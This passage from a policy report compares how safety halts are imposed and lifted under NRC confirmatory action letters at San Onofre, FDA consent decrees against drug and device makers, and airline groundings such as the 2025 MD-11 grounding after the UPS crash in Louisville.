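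The ruling's role in the closure is uncertain. Friends of the Earth's press release *San Onofre* (2013) credits the ruling with leading to the shutdown. A trade press article, *CPUC Argues SONGS Settlement Lawsuit is Moot* (Herchenroeder 2017), attributes the shutdown to a generator problem that was too expensive to fix. Both may be right, since a hearing would have added months of uncertainty to a plant that was already losing money. But Edison had other reasons to shut the plant. Unit 3 was far more badly damaged, and Edison had told the board that closing the CAL for that reactor would probably take several years.

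Since there was no longer a restart to dispute, the staff asked the Commission to vacate the ruling, which would cancel its legal effect. Two environmental groups, Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council, opposed the request, as did the states of New York and Vermont. The Commission granted it on 5 December 2013 in CLI-13-09, the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2013). It followed its usual practice for cases that become moot before review, and took no position on whether the judges had been right. The vacated ruling remains public, and future litigants may cite it for any persuasive value its reasoning has.

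Allison Macfarlane, then the NRC's chairman, accepted that precedent required vacating the ruling but questioned the practice. She worried that it would look like a rejection of the ruling, although the Commission had not considered its merits. Three judges answered yes to the question that Friends of the Earth raised, and no higher body has decided whether they were correct.

### The people outside the agreement

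A CAL is an agreement between the NRC and a reactor's operator, and the people who live nearby are not party to it. At San Onofre, Edison and the NRC staff were to decide at what power to run a damaged reactor, for how long, and on what evidence. If they had decided wrongly, other people would have been exposed to the radiation.

The NRC published the letter and held public meetings, and groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists could send in detailed technical criticism, but the NRC did not have to answer it. In a hearing, a group that shows it has a stake and a specific, supported objection becomes a party to the case. Independent judges must then rule on the objection, and the group can appeal, eventually to the federal courts.

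The case also proceeded without the main document in which Edison had considered whether it needed a licence amendment. Edison said publicly that it had analysed its restart plan under 10 CFR 50.59, but nobody filed the analysis with the board, and the board turned down Friends of the Earth's request to see it.

In their *Joint Answer by Friends of the Earth* (2013), Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council drew from the ruling a general rule that NRC staff may not use an enforcement tool such as a CAL in place of a licensing review when the licensee wants to do something outside its licence. The rule rightly focuses on the restart, because outsiders seldom have a safety reason to object when a company agrees to stop. They are much more likely to object to the exit condition, which the company and the regulator may negotiate months later, when the company is losing money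 every day.

The other route open to the public was slow. The Commission had sent the claim about the original replacement to the agency's senior manager. The NRC notice on that claim, *Southern California Edison; San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station, Units 2 and 3* (2015), appeared more than three years after the petition and two years after the plant had closed.

Outsiders did not all want the same thing. According to Herchenroeder, a settlement that California's utility regulator approved in 2014 required the state's electricity customers to pay $3.3 billion of the $4.7 billion cost of closing the plant. A customer might well have preferred a quick restart, while someone living near the plant might have preferred that it stay shut. A hearing on reactor safety would have given the neighbour a better chance than the customer to be heard.

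### Would hearings make halts slower or rarer?

The main argument against hearings is that they delay safety measures. If the NRC had to hold one before issuing every CAL, a dangerous activity might continue in the meantime. At San Onofre, though, both reactors were already shut down, and Friends of the Earth wanted a hearing before they restarted. Delay would have cost Edison money and left California with less electricity, but it would not have left a damaged reactor running.

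The objection is stronger where the company agrees to operate more cautiously instead of stopping. Suppose a reactor's owner offers to cut power from 100% to 70% while it investigates worn tubes. If this counts as a licence amendment because the licence assumes full power, the owner may be slower to offer. The courts have not held that such a restriction is an amendment. In 1985 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to let a reactor at Three Mile Island restart under extra restrictions without an amendment, because nothing showed that the owner needed an amendment to comply with the restrictions.

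Edison's warning that licensees would stop agreeing to CALs is harder to test. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board answered that the case was exceptional and that its ruling would not bind anyone else, so other licensees had no reason to take it into account. Macfarlane also doubted that leaving the ruling in place would affect future CALs. But the board did not address the main question of what licensees would do if hearings became normal. It was also premature in expecting the ruling to have little influence, because opponents of new steam generators at Davis-Besse were citing it within a week.

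Neither side gave an example of a licensee that had refused a CAL for fear of a hearing. Refusals are likely to be rare, at least for serious problems, because the regulator would probably issue an order instead, and an order also brings hearing rights. The threat of a hearing would discourage agreement more if the regulator could not issue an order and the company could carry on as before.

A further reply is that the regulator already represents the public. Five days before the ruling, the NRC (2013) assured a member of Congress that it would not allow a restart until it was satisfied about safety. By then its staff had sent Edison more than 70 requests for information, and one of them had exposed the conflict with the licence before Friends of the Earth filed its brief. This is fairly good evidence that the staff were doing their job. But the same system had let Edison decide for itself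 that the new generators needed no licence amendment. A hearing in 2009 might not have found the fault either, since nobody had seen this kind of wear before, but someone outside the company would have had a chance to question the design.

Even a formal amendment would not have guaranteed a hearing before the restart. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC put an amendment into effect while a hearing request is pending if it finds that the change involves "no significant hazards consideration". The NRC staff had proposed this finding for Edison's April application, and Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council complained that they had too little information to comment on it properly. If the NRC had adopted the finding and granted the amendment, Unit 2 could have restarted before any judge heard the objections.

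## A promise entered by a court, the FDA consent decree

Edison's promise not to restart San Onofre rested on a letter it had agreed with the NRC. An FDA consent decree takes effect only when a federal judge enters it as an order, so a company that breaks it disobeys a court.

A decree is therefore much harder to abandon than a confirmatory action letter, but it takes far longer to arrange. In two recent cases the company had stopped the work in question before the judge signed, so the decree's main effect was to take away its freedom to restart.

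### From inspection to decree

The process usually begins with an inspection. If FDA inspectors find problems at a factory, they give the company a list of observations on Form FDA 483. If the company's response does not satisfy the agency, the FDA often sends a warning letter, which sets out the violations and asks the company to correct them. The IADC (2023), an association of defence lawyers, notes that the FDA typically gives a company the chance to comply voluntarily before it takes enforcement action.

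The law does not require the FDA to be this patient. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021), the agency can seek an injunction without prior notice, but notice helps to show a court that the company resisted correction. Government trial lawyers were also "often reluctant" to file a case unless they believed that the FDA had exhausted its own procedures, according to the manual's 2008 edition. A company that repeatedly promises repairs and doesn't make them strengthens the FDA's case for an injunction.

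The FDA has to persuade more people than the NRC does before it can force a halt. Its field staff, lawyers and the centre responsible for the product (drugs, devices or food, for example) all review the case. The chief counsel's office drafts a decree and refers the case to the Justice Department. The government generally offers the company the draft before suing. If the company signs, the government files its complaint and the decree together and asks a judge to approve the decree. If the company refuses, the government normally files the complaint and asks the court to impose an injunction.

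In an emergency, the FDA can move faster by asking a judge for a temporary restraining order, which the judge can sometimes grant without hearing from the company. The order lasts ten days and can be extended for another ten. The FDA aims to file its request within 30 days of its latest evidence. For a preliminary injunction, which stays in force while the case continues, it wants evidence no more than 60 days old.

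The 2008 manual also set deadlines for ordinary cases. Local staff had ten working days after an inspection to sign off on a recommendation, and the chief counsel's office had ten to send the case to the Justice Department. Several of the decrees described here came years after the first bad inspection, so most of the delay probably came from attempts at voluntary correction and from negotiation rather than paperwork.

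### Why companies sign

If a company refuses to sign, the government must prove its case at trial, but only by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning its allegations are more likely true than not. It does not have to show that anyone was harmed. The government wins nearly all the injunction cases it files, so a company's lawyers rarely have reason to be optimistic about a trial.

Signing a consent decree lets a company avoid a trial and the public testimony it would involve. The company can also deny wrongdoing, which is useful if customers are suing. Philips (2024) describes a consent decree as an alternative to litigation and says it admitted none of the government's allegations by signing the one against its Respironics business, which makes breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea. It also calls the decree a "roadmap" for restoring the business. When Philips announced the terms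 in January 2024, it set aside €363 million for the consequences but left its group financial forecast unchanged. A large known cost may be easier to explain to shareholders than a lawsuit of unknown length.

The company gets little in return. Weinman and colleagues quote an FDA attorney who wrote in 1978 that a decree had to contain "essentially the Agency's terms", because the agency brought only cases it expected to win. The few terms open to negotiation can still matter a great deal.

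### A contract and a judgment

A consent decree is partly a contract, because its terms come from an agreement. A court deciding what the company promised will start from the words the parties chose. But the decree is also a judgment, so the company can't cancel it by paying compensation, as it might with an ordinary contract, and a judge can punish a breach as contempt. The nearest nuclear counterpart, the confirmatory order, is also legally binding, but the NRC issues it without a judge.

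A judge can also change a decree over one party's objection. The leading case is *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1992. Officials in Boston had agreed to build a jail with one inmate per cell, but the number of inmates then grew, and the sheriff asked to put two in some cells. The Court rejected an older, much stricter test and held that a party seeking a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly and that the proposed change suits the new circumstances. A party ordinarily cannot rely on events it expected when it signed.

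*Rufo* concerned a public jail, so a drug company might first have to persuade the judge that the same test applied to it. Even then, the company could not expect relief merely because repairs proved expensive, since anyone signing a decree expects to spend money on them. It would have a better argument if Congress had since legalised the practice the decree forbids.

A decree is easier to change when both sides want the change. After the drug maker Ben Venue Laboratories sold its factories to Xellia, the court entered a modified decree that made Xellia responsible. Some decrees also let the parties extend deadlines in writing without asking the judge.

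### What Med-Pharmex agreed to

Med-Pharmex made animal drugs in Pomona, California. The government sued it in 2020, alleging that it had broken the rules of good manufacturing practice, which cover matters such as cleanliness, testing and record-keeping. Unlike most companies, Med-Pharmex settled only after the government had filed suit. It agreed to the terms in the *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2021), which a judge of the US District Court for the Central District of California signed on 19 November 2021.

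The decree forbids Med-Pharmex to make or distribute sterile drugs, such as injections and eye drops, until it meets a list of conditions. The company told the court that it had stopped making them in about July 2020 and did not intend to start again. It could keep making its other drugs if it followed the law and hired an outside auditor. The auditor had to inspect the factory at least every four months for two years, and then at least once a year for three more.

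To resume sterile production, the company would have to go through these steps:

1. It hires an independent expert, who may have no other personal or financial ties to the company's officers, employees or their families.
2. The expert inspects the factory, checks whether the company has corrected every problem on the FDA's inspection lists since February 2016, and certifies that it now complies.
3. The company offers to destroy its remaining stock of sterile drugs under FDA supervision.
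4. The FDA carries out any inspection it thinks necessary, at the company's expense.
5. The FDA writes to the company that it appears to comply and may resume.

The last step is the exit condition, and under the decree the FDA's silence never counts as permission. The agency has 45 business days to respond to the expert's report. But if it decides that it must inspect the factory itself, it only has to begin "as soon as is practicable", so a factory that is ready to reopen could still have a long wait. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2016), against the drug compounder Downing Labs, is fairer to the company on this point because it requires the FDA to start its inspection within 45 days of hearing that the work is finished.

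The company chooses and pays the expert, which is an obvious weakness. FDA policy is not to approve or reject the choice, though the agency may refuse to accept the expert's report. Other decrees have tighter controls. Downing Labs needed the FDA to approve the expert's work plan before the inspection could begin. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2022) requires the drug maker Morton Grove Pharmaceuticals to let its auditor talk to the FDA without the company's presence, knowledge or approval.

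#### A new stop by letter

The FDA can also order Med-Pharmex to stop making any or all of its drugs, including those the decree currently allows. It can do this by letter, without asking the judge, if it finds that the company has broken the decree or the drug laws, or that further corrections are necessary. The company then needs the FDA's written permission to resume, and the agency has 45 business days to answer a request.

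Med-Pharmex normally has ten business days to object to an order. The FDA must then confirm, change or withdraw the order, and must explain its reasons unless it withdraws it. If the FDA confirms the order, the company must obey immediately, even if it goes to court. The company gets no chance to object beforehand if the order states that the matter raises significant public health concerns. Morton Grove has no objection period and must obey every order as soon as it arrives.

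A court can overturn the FDA's decision only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means the agency had no reasonable basis for it. The judge looks only at the written record the FDA had when it decided, and neither side may seek further evidence. If Med-Pharmex thought an inspector had misread a laboratory test, it would have to add its explanation to that record before the FDA made its final decision.

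A company that signs a decree makes a large concession. The FDA ordinarily has to ask a court to close a drug factory, but under the decree it can order the closure itself, much as the NRC can order any reactor to shut down.

#### Damages, contempt and the way out

If Med-Pharmex breaks the decree, it owes liquidated damages of $5,000 for each violation and another $5,000 for each day the violation continues. It also owes five times the retail value of any adulterated drugs it ships. These damages can't exceed $250,000 in a calendar year. A single continuing violation would reach that cap in 49 days, and one shipment of adulterated drugs worth $50,000 at retail would reach it immediately.

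For a company with large sales, a cap that low would be a tolerable business expense. Weinman and colleagues report a much higher cap, $20 million a year, in a decree against PharMEDium, and one of $1 million in total in a decree against Aegerion. The cap at Med-Pharmex doesn't limit the FDA's power to close the factory or the court's power to punish contempt, which are the stronger deterrents. If the government wins a contempt case, the company must also pay the government's legal and investigative costs.

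Permission to resume production does not end the decree. The earliest Med-Pharmex could ask the court to release it is after 60 months, on 19 November 2026. The government has promised not to oppose the request if the company has met all its obligations and, in the FDA's judgment, has complied continuously for at least 60 months. This five-year period is typical. The FDA does not ordinarily ask courts to end decrees, so a company that never asks may stay under one indefinitely.

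### When companies break a decree

The FDA distinguishes two kinds of contempt. Civil contempt is meant to force compliance, and a judge can fine the company daily or jail its executives until they obey. Criminal contempt punishes past violations, even if they have since obeyed.

The FDA wants executives among the defendants partly because the threat of jail only works against people. It also thinks named executives will take a more active interest in fixing the problem and will find it harder to escape an injunction by changing the company's name. Weinman and colleagues found only one case in their count in which the government named no individual. The FDA's *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Philips Respironics* lists Roy Jakobs, chief executive of the whole Philips group, among the defendants.

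The FDA seldom uses its power to order a new stop or recall by letter, at least in public. Weinman and colleagues knew of fewer than ten publicised uses in about two decades. Companies under decrees may mostly comply, or the FDA may be reluctant to close factories, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

When the FDA does use the power, it can act quickly. In January 2014, its inspectors found that staff at the drug maker Ranbaxy's factory in Toansa, India, were retesting failed materials until they got acceptable results. Less than two weeks after the inspection ended, the FDA used a 2012 decree against Ranbaxy to stop the factory from making ingredients for the American market.

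In other cases the FDA has imposed fines and let the work continue. In June 2010 it fined the American Red Cross about $16 million for failures under a 2003 decree covering its blood services. The Red Cross supplied a large share of the country's blood, so closing those services would have endangered patients. A fine is a weaker response than a shutdown, but it is a more credible threat when everyone knows that the regulator cannot risk a shutdown.

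### Time to stop and time under the decree

A consent decree is often dated much later than the halt, so people can easily overestimate how quickly a decree stops anything.

| | Med-Pharmex | Morton Grove | Philips Respironics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest inspection findings cited | February 2016 | April 2011 | Second half of 2021 |
| Company's own stop or recall | Stop, about July 2020 | Stop, August 2022 | Recall, June 2021 |
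| Decree entered | 19 November 2021 | 19 August 2022 | 9 April 2024 |
| Resumption | None planned when it signed | None planned when it signed | Not by 10 February 2026 |

Med-Pharmex stopped on its own more than four years after the earliest findings, and the decree came sixteen months later. Morton Grove's decree came more than eleven years after the earliest findings there. By then the company had decided to close its factory and sell the site, citing commercial reasons.

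These intervals probably overstate how long the FDA tolerated a serious danger, because the 2011 or 2016 findings may have been much milder than the later ones. But long gaps are not unusual. At Downing Labs, inspectors recorded problems in April 2013, July 2014 and October 2015 before the January 2016 decree. The US District Court for the District of Vermont's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2022), against the compounder Edge Pharma, cites findings from as early as 2014, about eight years earlier.

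Philips recalled breathing machines before the inspection that led to its decree. It announced the recall in June 2021 because foam inside the machines could break down and release particles and gases. Medtrade's *The Philips Respironics Consent Decree* (2024) dates the FDA's inspection of the company's factory in Murrysville, Pennsylvania, to the second half of 2021 and the start of talks about a decree to July 2022. The talks took about eighteen months to produce announced terms. The government filed its complaint on 4 April 2024, and the judge ordered the decree five days later.

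So the judge's part took less than a week, and the negotiation took most of the time. The delay would have been more dangerous if Philips had not already been repairing or replacing the affected machines under the recall. The decree went beyond the recall and, according to Medtrade, ordered Philips to stop making most of its sleep and respiratory devices at three Pennsylvania factories, and distributing them from there, until it met certain conditions. Philips has to correct its manufacturing, finish the repairs and refunds under the recall, and give the FDA an outside expert's certification. According to ProPublica's *After Recall, Philips Must Launch New Safeguards in DOJ Agreement*, it also faces regular inspections for five years.

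As of 10 February 2026, almost two years after the decree, Philips (2026) still said it would resume American sales of new machines only when it had met those requirements. *Philips settles sleep apnoea case with US regulators for €288m* (Darroch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company agreed in principle with the Justice Department to settle the government's case over the machines. Paying the settlement does not by itself satisfy the decree's conditions for resuming sales.

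Other halts under a decree are much shorter. Cantrell Drug Company, a compounder that signed a decree in 2018, fixed its problems and got the FDA's permission to resume after only five months. By then it had declared bankruptcy, and it closed soon afterwards. Philips could rely on income from its other businesses while it waited, but Cantrell could not survive five months without its main product. An exit condition that is merely expensive for a diversified company can therefore close one that depends on the halted product, even if the FDA acts promptly.

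### Keeping necessary drugs in production

A complete stop can harm patients if nobody else makes the drug. The FDA's lawyers must consult its product specialists about this risk when they draft a decree, and some decrees leave parts of a factory running.

Ben Venue's 2013 consent decree allowed the company to continue making more than 100 drugs, 20 of which were on the FDA's list of drugs in short supply, according to The Pink Sheet's *Drug Shortages Give Ben Venue Relief In FDA Consent Decree*. The company had to prove that it followed good manufacturing practice before it could make its other drugs.

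At least 80 of the permitted drugs were not on the shortage list, so the list accounts for only a small part of the exemption. There may have been good reasons to permit the others, since a drug that isn't scarce can become scarce if its only manufacturer closes. But with more than 100 exceptions, the halt was modest, and patients continued to receive drugs from a company that had not yet shown the FDA that its manufacturing was sound.

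Morton Grove's decree addresses the same problem by defining a drug as medically necessary if it treats, prevents or diagnoses a serious condition and no adequate source or substitute is readily available. Three drugs qualified when the judge signed the decree, including a liquid form of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine. The FDA can add or remove drugs at its sole discretion, so it can respond to a new shortage without returning to court. Customers must receive a notice of the FDA's findings so that they can decide whether to switch to something else. These provisions would matter only if Morton Grove changed its mind about closing, but they show how a decree can be flexible without leaving the choice to the company.

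Exemptions may also leave a company in less of a hurry to fix its other products, because it still earns money from the permitted ones. The Philips decree addresses this by making the company hand over part of its revenue from medically necessary machines sold in the United States until it meets the conditions for resuming normal sales. It may sell masks, other accessories and replacement parts without these payments, and it can continue to sell new machines abroad.

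Lawyers call such payments disgorgement. The food and drug statute does not expressly authorise them, but companies lost all three notable challenges to disgorgement or the related remedy of restitution. According to Weinman and colleagues, the largest such payment under any decree was the $500 million that Schering-Plough agreed to pay in 2002. The government had rarely asked for disgorgement in the years before they wrote, and the Philips decree revived it.

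The FDA can also let a factory reopen in stages. Edge Pharma's outside expert may certify only some categories of drugs, and the FDA may then let the company resume making those while the rest remain stopped. This rewards the company early for fixing part of its operation, and it is probably safer than an exemption because the permitted drugs have passed a review.

### How many decrees there are, and who brings the cases now

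Decrees are rare compared with inspections and warning letters. Weinman and colleagues found that the government filed ten to fifteen injunction cases a year from 2013 to 2019, and five from January to mid-November 2020, when the pandemic disrupted enforcement. More than half of the cases involved food or dietary supplements. Only nine cases in almost eight years accused makers of human drugs (other than compounders) or medical devices of breaking manufacturing-quality rules, and only three of those came after 2015.

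Weinman and colleagues suggest that inspections, warning letters and earlier decrees may have persuaded large manufacturers to comply without a lawsuit. That is plausible, but the same figures would appear if the FDA had become less willing to bring difficult cases against them.

Settlement has long been the usual outcome. An FDA attorney wrote in 1980 that every injunction case during his time at the agency had ended in a consent decree. In the count by Weinman and colleagues, only two closed cases ended without an injunction, and neither was much of a victory for the defendant. One company had to give up money. In the other case, both sides asked the court to dismiss the suit after the firm's president had died, its products had been destroyed and its factory had been sold.

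The Justice Department has since reorganised the offices that bring these cases. It decided to close its Consumer Protection Branch by 30 September 2025 and announced a replacement five days before the deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Launches New “Enforcement & Affirmative Litigation Branch,” Replacing Consumer Protection Branch* (2025). Mondaq's *DOJ Eliminates the Consumer Protection Branch* reports that the new branch leads civil enforcement under the statutes that the FDA administers, which would include injunctions. Criminal cases went to a separate Health & Safety Unit. Hogan Lovells' *Branching off* notes that the department created this unit without an announcement and that the number of its prosecutors was not publicly known.

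Lawyers on a panel described in Mondaq's *Consumer Protection Still Open for Business* (2026) said nobody yet knew how the two offices would divide cases, though the article argues that the reorganisation does not mean a retreat. The count by Weinman and colleagues ends almost five years before the change, so it can't show whether the government now seeks fewer decrees. If it does, the effect would extend beyond the companies it might have sued, because a manufacturer that no longer expects a lawsuit has less reason to sign a decree or to fix its factory after a warning letter.

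## Stopping before being told to, airlines' voluntary groundings

An airline that voluntarily grounds its aircraft can fly them again without permission, unless the FAA steps in, whereas a drug maker that has stopped production under a consent decree usually needs a letter from the FDA to restart. Some airlines ground aircraft within hours of an accident, despite the considerable cost. In November 2025, UPS and FedEx grounded their MD-11s, which are three-engined cargo jets, the day before the FAA banned the model from flying.

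### Who can start one

The decision to ground a fleet belongs to the airline's management, which controls the schedule and is responsible for the condition of the aircraft. A captain can refuse to fly a particular aircraft, but that stops only one flight. Pilots and cabin crew who want the whole fleet grounded have to persuade management, usually through their unions. In March 2019 the union for American Airlines' flight attendants urged the company to consider grounding its 737 MAX jets, but American kept flying them until the government stopped it.

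The manufacturer can't ground an airline's aircraft either. Airlines take its advice seriously because it knows the design and receives fault reports from many operators, while each airline sees mainly its own.

An airline that voluntarily grounds its aircraft is not bound to keep them grounded, because it has promised nobody that it will. UPS described its MD-11 grounding as temporary and gave no condition for ending it. Without the FAA's action, UPS could have flown the aircraft on Saturday afternoon if its engineers had been satisfied by that morning. An airline may not knowingly fly an unairworthy aircraft, but in the first days after an accident nobody knows whether the rest of the fleet is airworthy.

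### The manufacturer's recommendation

Manufacturers send airlines several grades of advice. According to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), service bulletins and alert service bulletins deal with notable or potentially critical safety problems, while service letters usually carry routine information. An airline can decline to follow any of this advice, even a recommendation to stop flying altogether, unless the FAA makes it compulsory through a directive.

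UPS had declined to act on Boeing's advice about the MD-11 before. Each wing engine hangs from a pylon, and two metal lugs hold a steel bearing where the back of the pylon joins the wing. After several bearings cracked, Boeing sent operators a service letter in May 2008 recommending a redesigned bearing and changes to their manuals. UPS evaluated the letter and decided it didn't need to act. Boeing updated the letter in February 2011. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, Boeing now told operators about four failures on three aircraft but said such a failure would not endanger a flight. UPS again took no action.

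Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, reports that UPS never required the detailed inspections needed to spot the problem, although Boeing had recommended them. UPS blames Boeing's mistaken assurance about the danger. This defence is partly fair, since Boeing's letters also left out the damage that broken bearings had done to the lugs. But it means that the airline's decision relied on Boeing's analysis, which the FAA had not checked closely enough to find the mistake.

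### The MD-11 from Tuesday to Saturday

On 4 November 2025, UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11, was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, for Honolulu when the left engine and its pylon tore away from the wing. The plane hit buildings just beyond the runway. The crash killed all three pilots and twelve people on the ground, one of whom died of their injuries 51 days later.

UPS (2025) issued statements on Wednesday and Thursday that offered condolences and named the crew, but did not mention a grounding.

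On Friday 7 November, Boeing recommended that MD-11 operators "suspend flight operations while additional engineering analysis is performed", according to Flightradar24's *Boeing recommends MD-11 operators suspend flights*. At 11:45 p.m. Eastern time, UPS announced that it was grounding its MD-11s immediately, a decision it said it made "proactively at the recommendation of the aircraft manufacturer". FedEx also announced a grounding late that evening and told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2025), that it would carry out a safety review on the manufacturer's recommendation.

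On Saturday 8 November, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that barred every MD-11 from flying. It had concluded that the unsafe condition probably existed, or would develop, in other aircraft of the same type.

UPS grounded its fleet before the FAA acted, as it later stressed, but only by about a day at most and after waiting three days for Boeing's advice. Whether the groundings were strictly voluntary depends on whether the airlines expected an FAA order. The order appeared so soon that the FAA was probably already preparing it on Friday night. Neither company mentioned an expected order in its announcement, so the groundings can't be confidently classed as voluntary.

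### What the order added

Kulisch writes in *FAA grounds all MD-11 freighter aircraft for inspection* that the FAA's directive "formalizes the voluntary decision" of UPS and FedEx. The directive also changed the halt in several ways.

The order covered every operator, including Western Global Airlines, a small cargo carrier in Florida that was not bound by the UPS and FedEx announcements. Western Global did not respond to a request for comment that weekend, according to *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded* (Duster, 2025). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) puts the number of affected American aircraft at 109, about twice as many as had flown in the previous week.

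To return an aircraft to service, the order also required operators to inspect it and make any necessary repairs by a method that a named FAA official had approved. Before the order, an airline's own engineers could have decided what to inspect and when the aircraft was fit to fly. After it, an airline needed approval even for a special flight, such as moving a grounded aircraft to a repair base.

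Finally, the FAA could extend the halt to other aircraft types. Boeing had addressed its 7 November recommendation only to MD-11 operators. On 14 November the FAA replaced its directive with one that also covered the older DC-10 and MD-10, whose engine mounts have a similar design. It estimated that the new directive affected 167 American aircraft.

When the FAA issued the first order, no approved inspection method existed. Boeing expected to have one by 14 November that would not require taking the engine mounts apart, according to a Western Global letter quoted in FreightWaves' *MD-11 freighters face ‘extended grounding’ for inspections, airline says*. FedEx's chief financial officer was also hopeful on 11 November that inspections would be fairly quick. By 21 November, Boeing had told Western Global that the aircraft would need highly invasive inspections, repairs and new parts, but could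 not say how long this would take.

Without the order, the airlines might have resumed flying in mid-November after a lighter inspection. They might also have waited, since they were following Boeing's advice and Boeing had become more cautious. The danger was real, because when UPS inspected its 26 aircraft soon after the crash, it found broken bearing parts on three.

### What six months on the ground cost

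| | UPS | FedEx | Western Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-11s at the time | 26 | 28, including three spares | About 6 active |
| Share of the fleet | About 9% | About 4% | About two-thirds of active aircraft |
| Reported effect | $137 million write-off, after tax | $145 million less operating income over two quarters | About 75 pilots furloughed |
| What happened next | Retired the type by the end of 2025 | Resumed in May 2026, with retirement planned by 2032 | Resumed in May 2026 with one aircraft |

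The grounding was expensive but manageable for FedEx. The company lost about 4% of its worldwide air cargo capacity during the busiest shipping season, and Airways reports that this reduced its operating income by $25 million in the quarter that included the crash. The grounding cost it another $120 million in the next quarter, the first with the MD-11s grounded throughout, according to STAT Times' *FedEx faces $120 million hit from MD‑11 fleet grounding in Q3 FY26*. FreightWaves' *FedEx anticipates MD-11 aircraft return in spring period* called the company's forecast of $175 million in extra costs a "blip" beside the $1.6 billion operating income it had just reported.

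Both large carriers had ways to replace the lost capacity. They combined flights, postponed maintenance that was not yet due, hired other airlines and sent some packages by road. UPS brought in Cargojet and Amerijet to fly smaller freighters on domestic routes.

UPS's $137 million is an imperfect measure of what the grounding cost, because it is an accounting loss on aircraft that UPS had been phasing out since 2023 and excludes the cost of hiring replacement aircraft.

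Apart from its MD-11s, Western Global had only about three active aircraft, all Boeing 747s, and it had emerged from bankruptcy about two years earlier. On 21 November it told its MD-11 pilots that it was furloughing them indefinitely from the next day, and said the situation "threatens the company's survival". A former employee said about 75 pilots were furloughed, roughly half of the company's total. A company in this position has a much stronger reason than UPS or FedEx to keep flying unless ordered to stop, so the order probably mattered most for Western Global, the smallest of the three.

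### Retirement at UPS, return at FedEx

UPS announced the grounding of its MD-11s as temporary, but it became permanent within eight weeks, without any regulator asking UPS to retire the aircraft. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, UPS (2026) said that it had accelerated its fleet modernisation and finished retiring the type.

In a letter of 24 April 2026, Morgan McGarvey, the congressman for Louisville, urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently, citing at least ten accidents since 1990 that had destroyed an aircraft (McGarvey, 2026). He also wrote that UPS retired its MD-11s over safety concerns, but in the results he cites, UPS gave modernisation as the reason.

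The FAA instead approved Boeing's plan for returning the aircraft to service. Operators had to fit new bearings and inspect the mounts more often. Kulisch's *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* reports that FedEx, which had helped Boeing develop the new part, made a test flight on 9 May and its first commercial flights the next day. According to Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review*, FedEx said the FAA had also validated its repairs and inspections. Western Global made a test flight on 21 May, but ch-aviation reported at the time that its thirteen other MD-11s remained inactive.

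By 30 September, FedEx had most of its 29 MD-11s back in service. In late November 2026, one overran a runway in Miami, and the NTSB is investigating. About a week later, FedEx announced an order for 16 Boeing freighters as it prepares to retire the MD-11 by 2032, according to Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026).

FedEx and UPS grounded the MD-11 on the same night, on the same advice, but made opposite decisions about its future. FedEx wanted the aircraft for its growing heavy cargo business, while UPS had already been replacing it. How quickly a company stops is therefore a poor guide to how much it wants to resume.

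### Three earlier episodes

On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. That night Alaska grounded all 65 of its MAX 9s for inspection. The next day it cleared 18 of them to fly again, because mechanics had inspected their door panels during recent heavy maintenance. The FAA then issued an emergency directive grounding about 171 MAX 9s, and Alaska took the 18 out of service again.

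Alaska had set its own condition for ending its grounding, and within a day the FAA had replaced it with a stricter one. On Monday, Alaska and United Airlines, the other American operator of the type, both reported finding loose hardware on some of their MAX 9s. These findings suggest that the FAA had good reason to insist on another inspection, though they don't show that any of the 18 aircraft were unsafe. The FAA approved an inspection method on 24 January, and Alaska resumed flights two days later.

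**United Airlines, February 2021.** On Saturday 20 February, a fan blade broke in a Pratt & Whitney PW4000-family engine on a United 777 that had just left Denver. On Sunday, FAA head Steve Dickson announced that the agency would order extra inspections of 777s with these engines and that some aircraft would probably have to leave service. United then said it was "voluntarily" withdrawing the 24 it was flying. Boeing also recommended that day that all operators suspend flights with these engines. The FAA issued its emergency directive on Tuesday 23 February, and United's aircraft did not return until May 2022.

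United grounded the planes before it had to, but it already knew an order was coming, so by the stricter test this grounding was agreed rather than voluntary.

**American carriers, March 2019.** On Sunday 10 March, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX 8 crashed, killing 157 people. Less than five months earlier, another MAX 8 had crashed in Indonesia, killing 189. On Monday, China ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX, and European regulators followed on Tuesday. The FAA said on Tuesday that it saw no basis for a grounding, and Boeing said it had full confidence in the aircraft.

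Southwest had 34 MAX jets, American had 24 and United had 14. All three kept flying them until 13 March, when the FAA grounded the planes after receiving new evidence that linked the two crashes. Boeing did not recommend a worldwide suspension until that day. The US ban lasted until November 2020.

### Which explanations fit

| Airline and date | Aircraft affected | Own accident? | Had Boeing advised a halt? | Had the FAA signalled an order? | Stopped before the order? |
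|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPS, November 2025 | 26, about 9% of the fleet | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| FedEx, November 2025 | 28, about 4% | No | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Alaska, January 2024 | 65, at least a fifth | Yes | No | Not publicly | Yes, but it soon cleared 18 to fly |
| United, January 2024 | 79, under a tenth | No | No | Not publicly | It announced no grounding of the whole type |
| United, February 2021 | 24 in use, under 5% | Yes | The same day | Yes | Yes |
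| Southwest, American and United, March 2019 | 34, 24 and 14, under 5% each | No | No | No, it had publicly rejected one | No |

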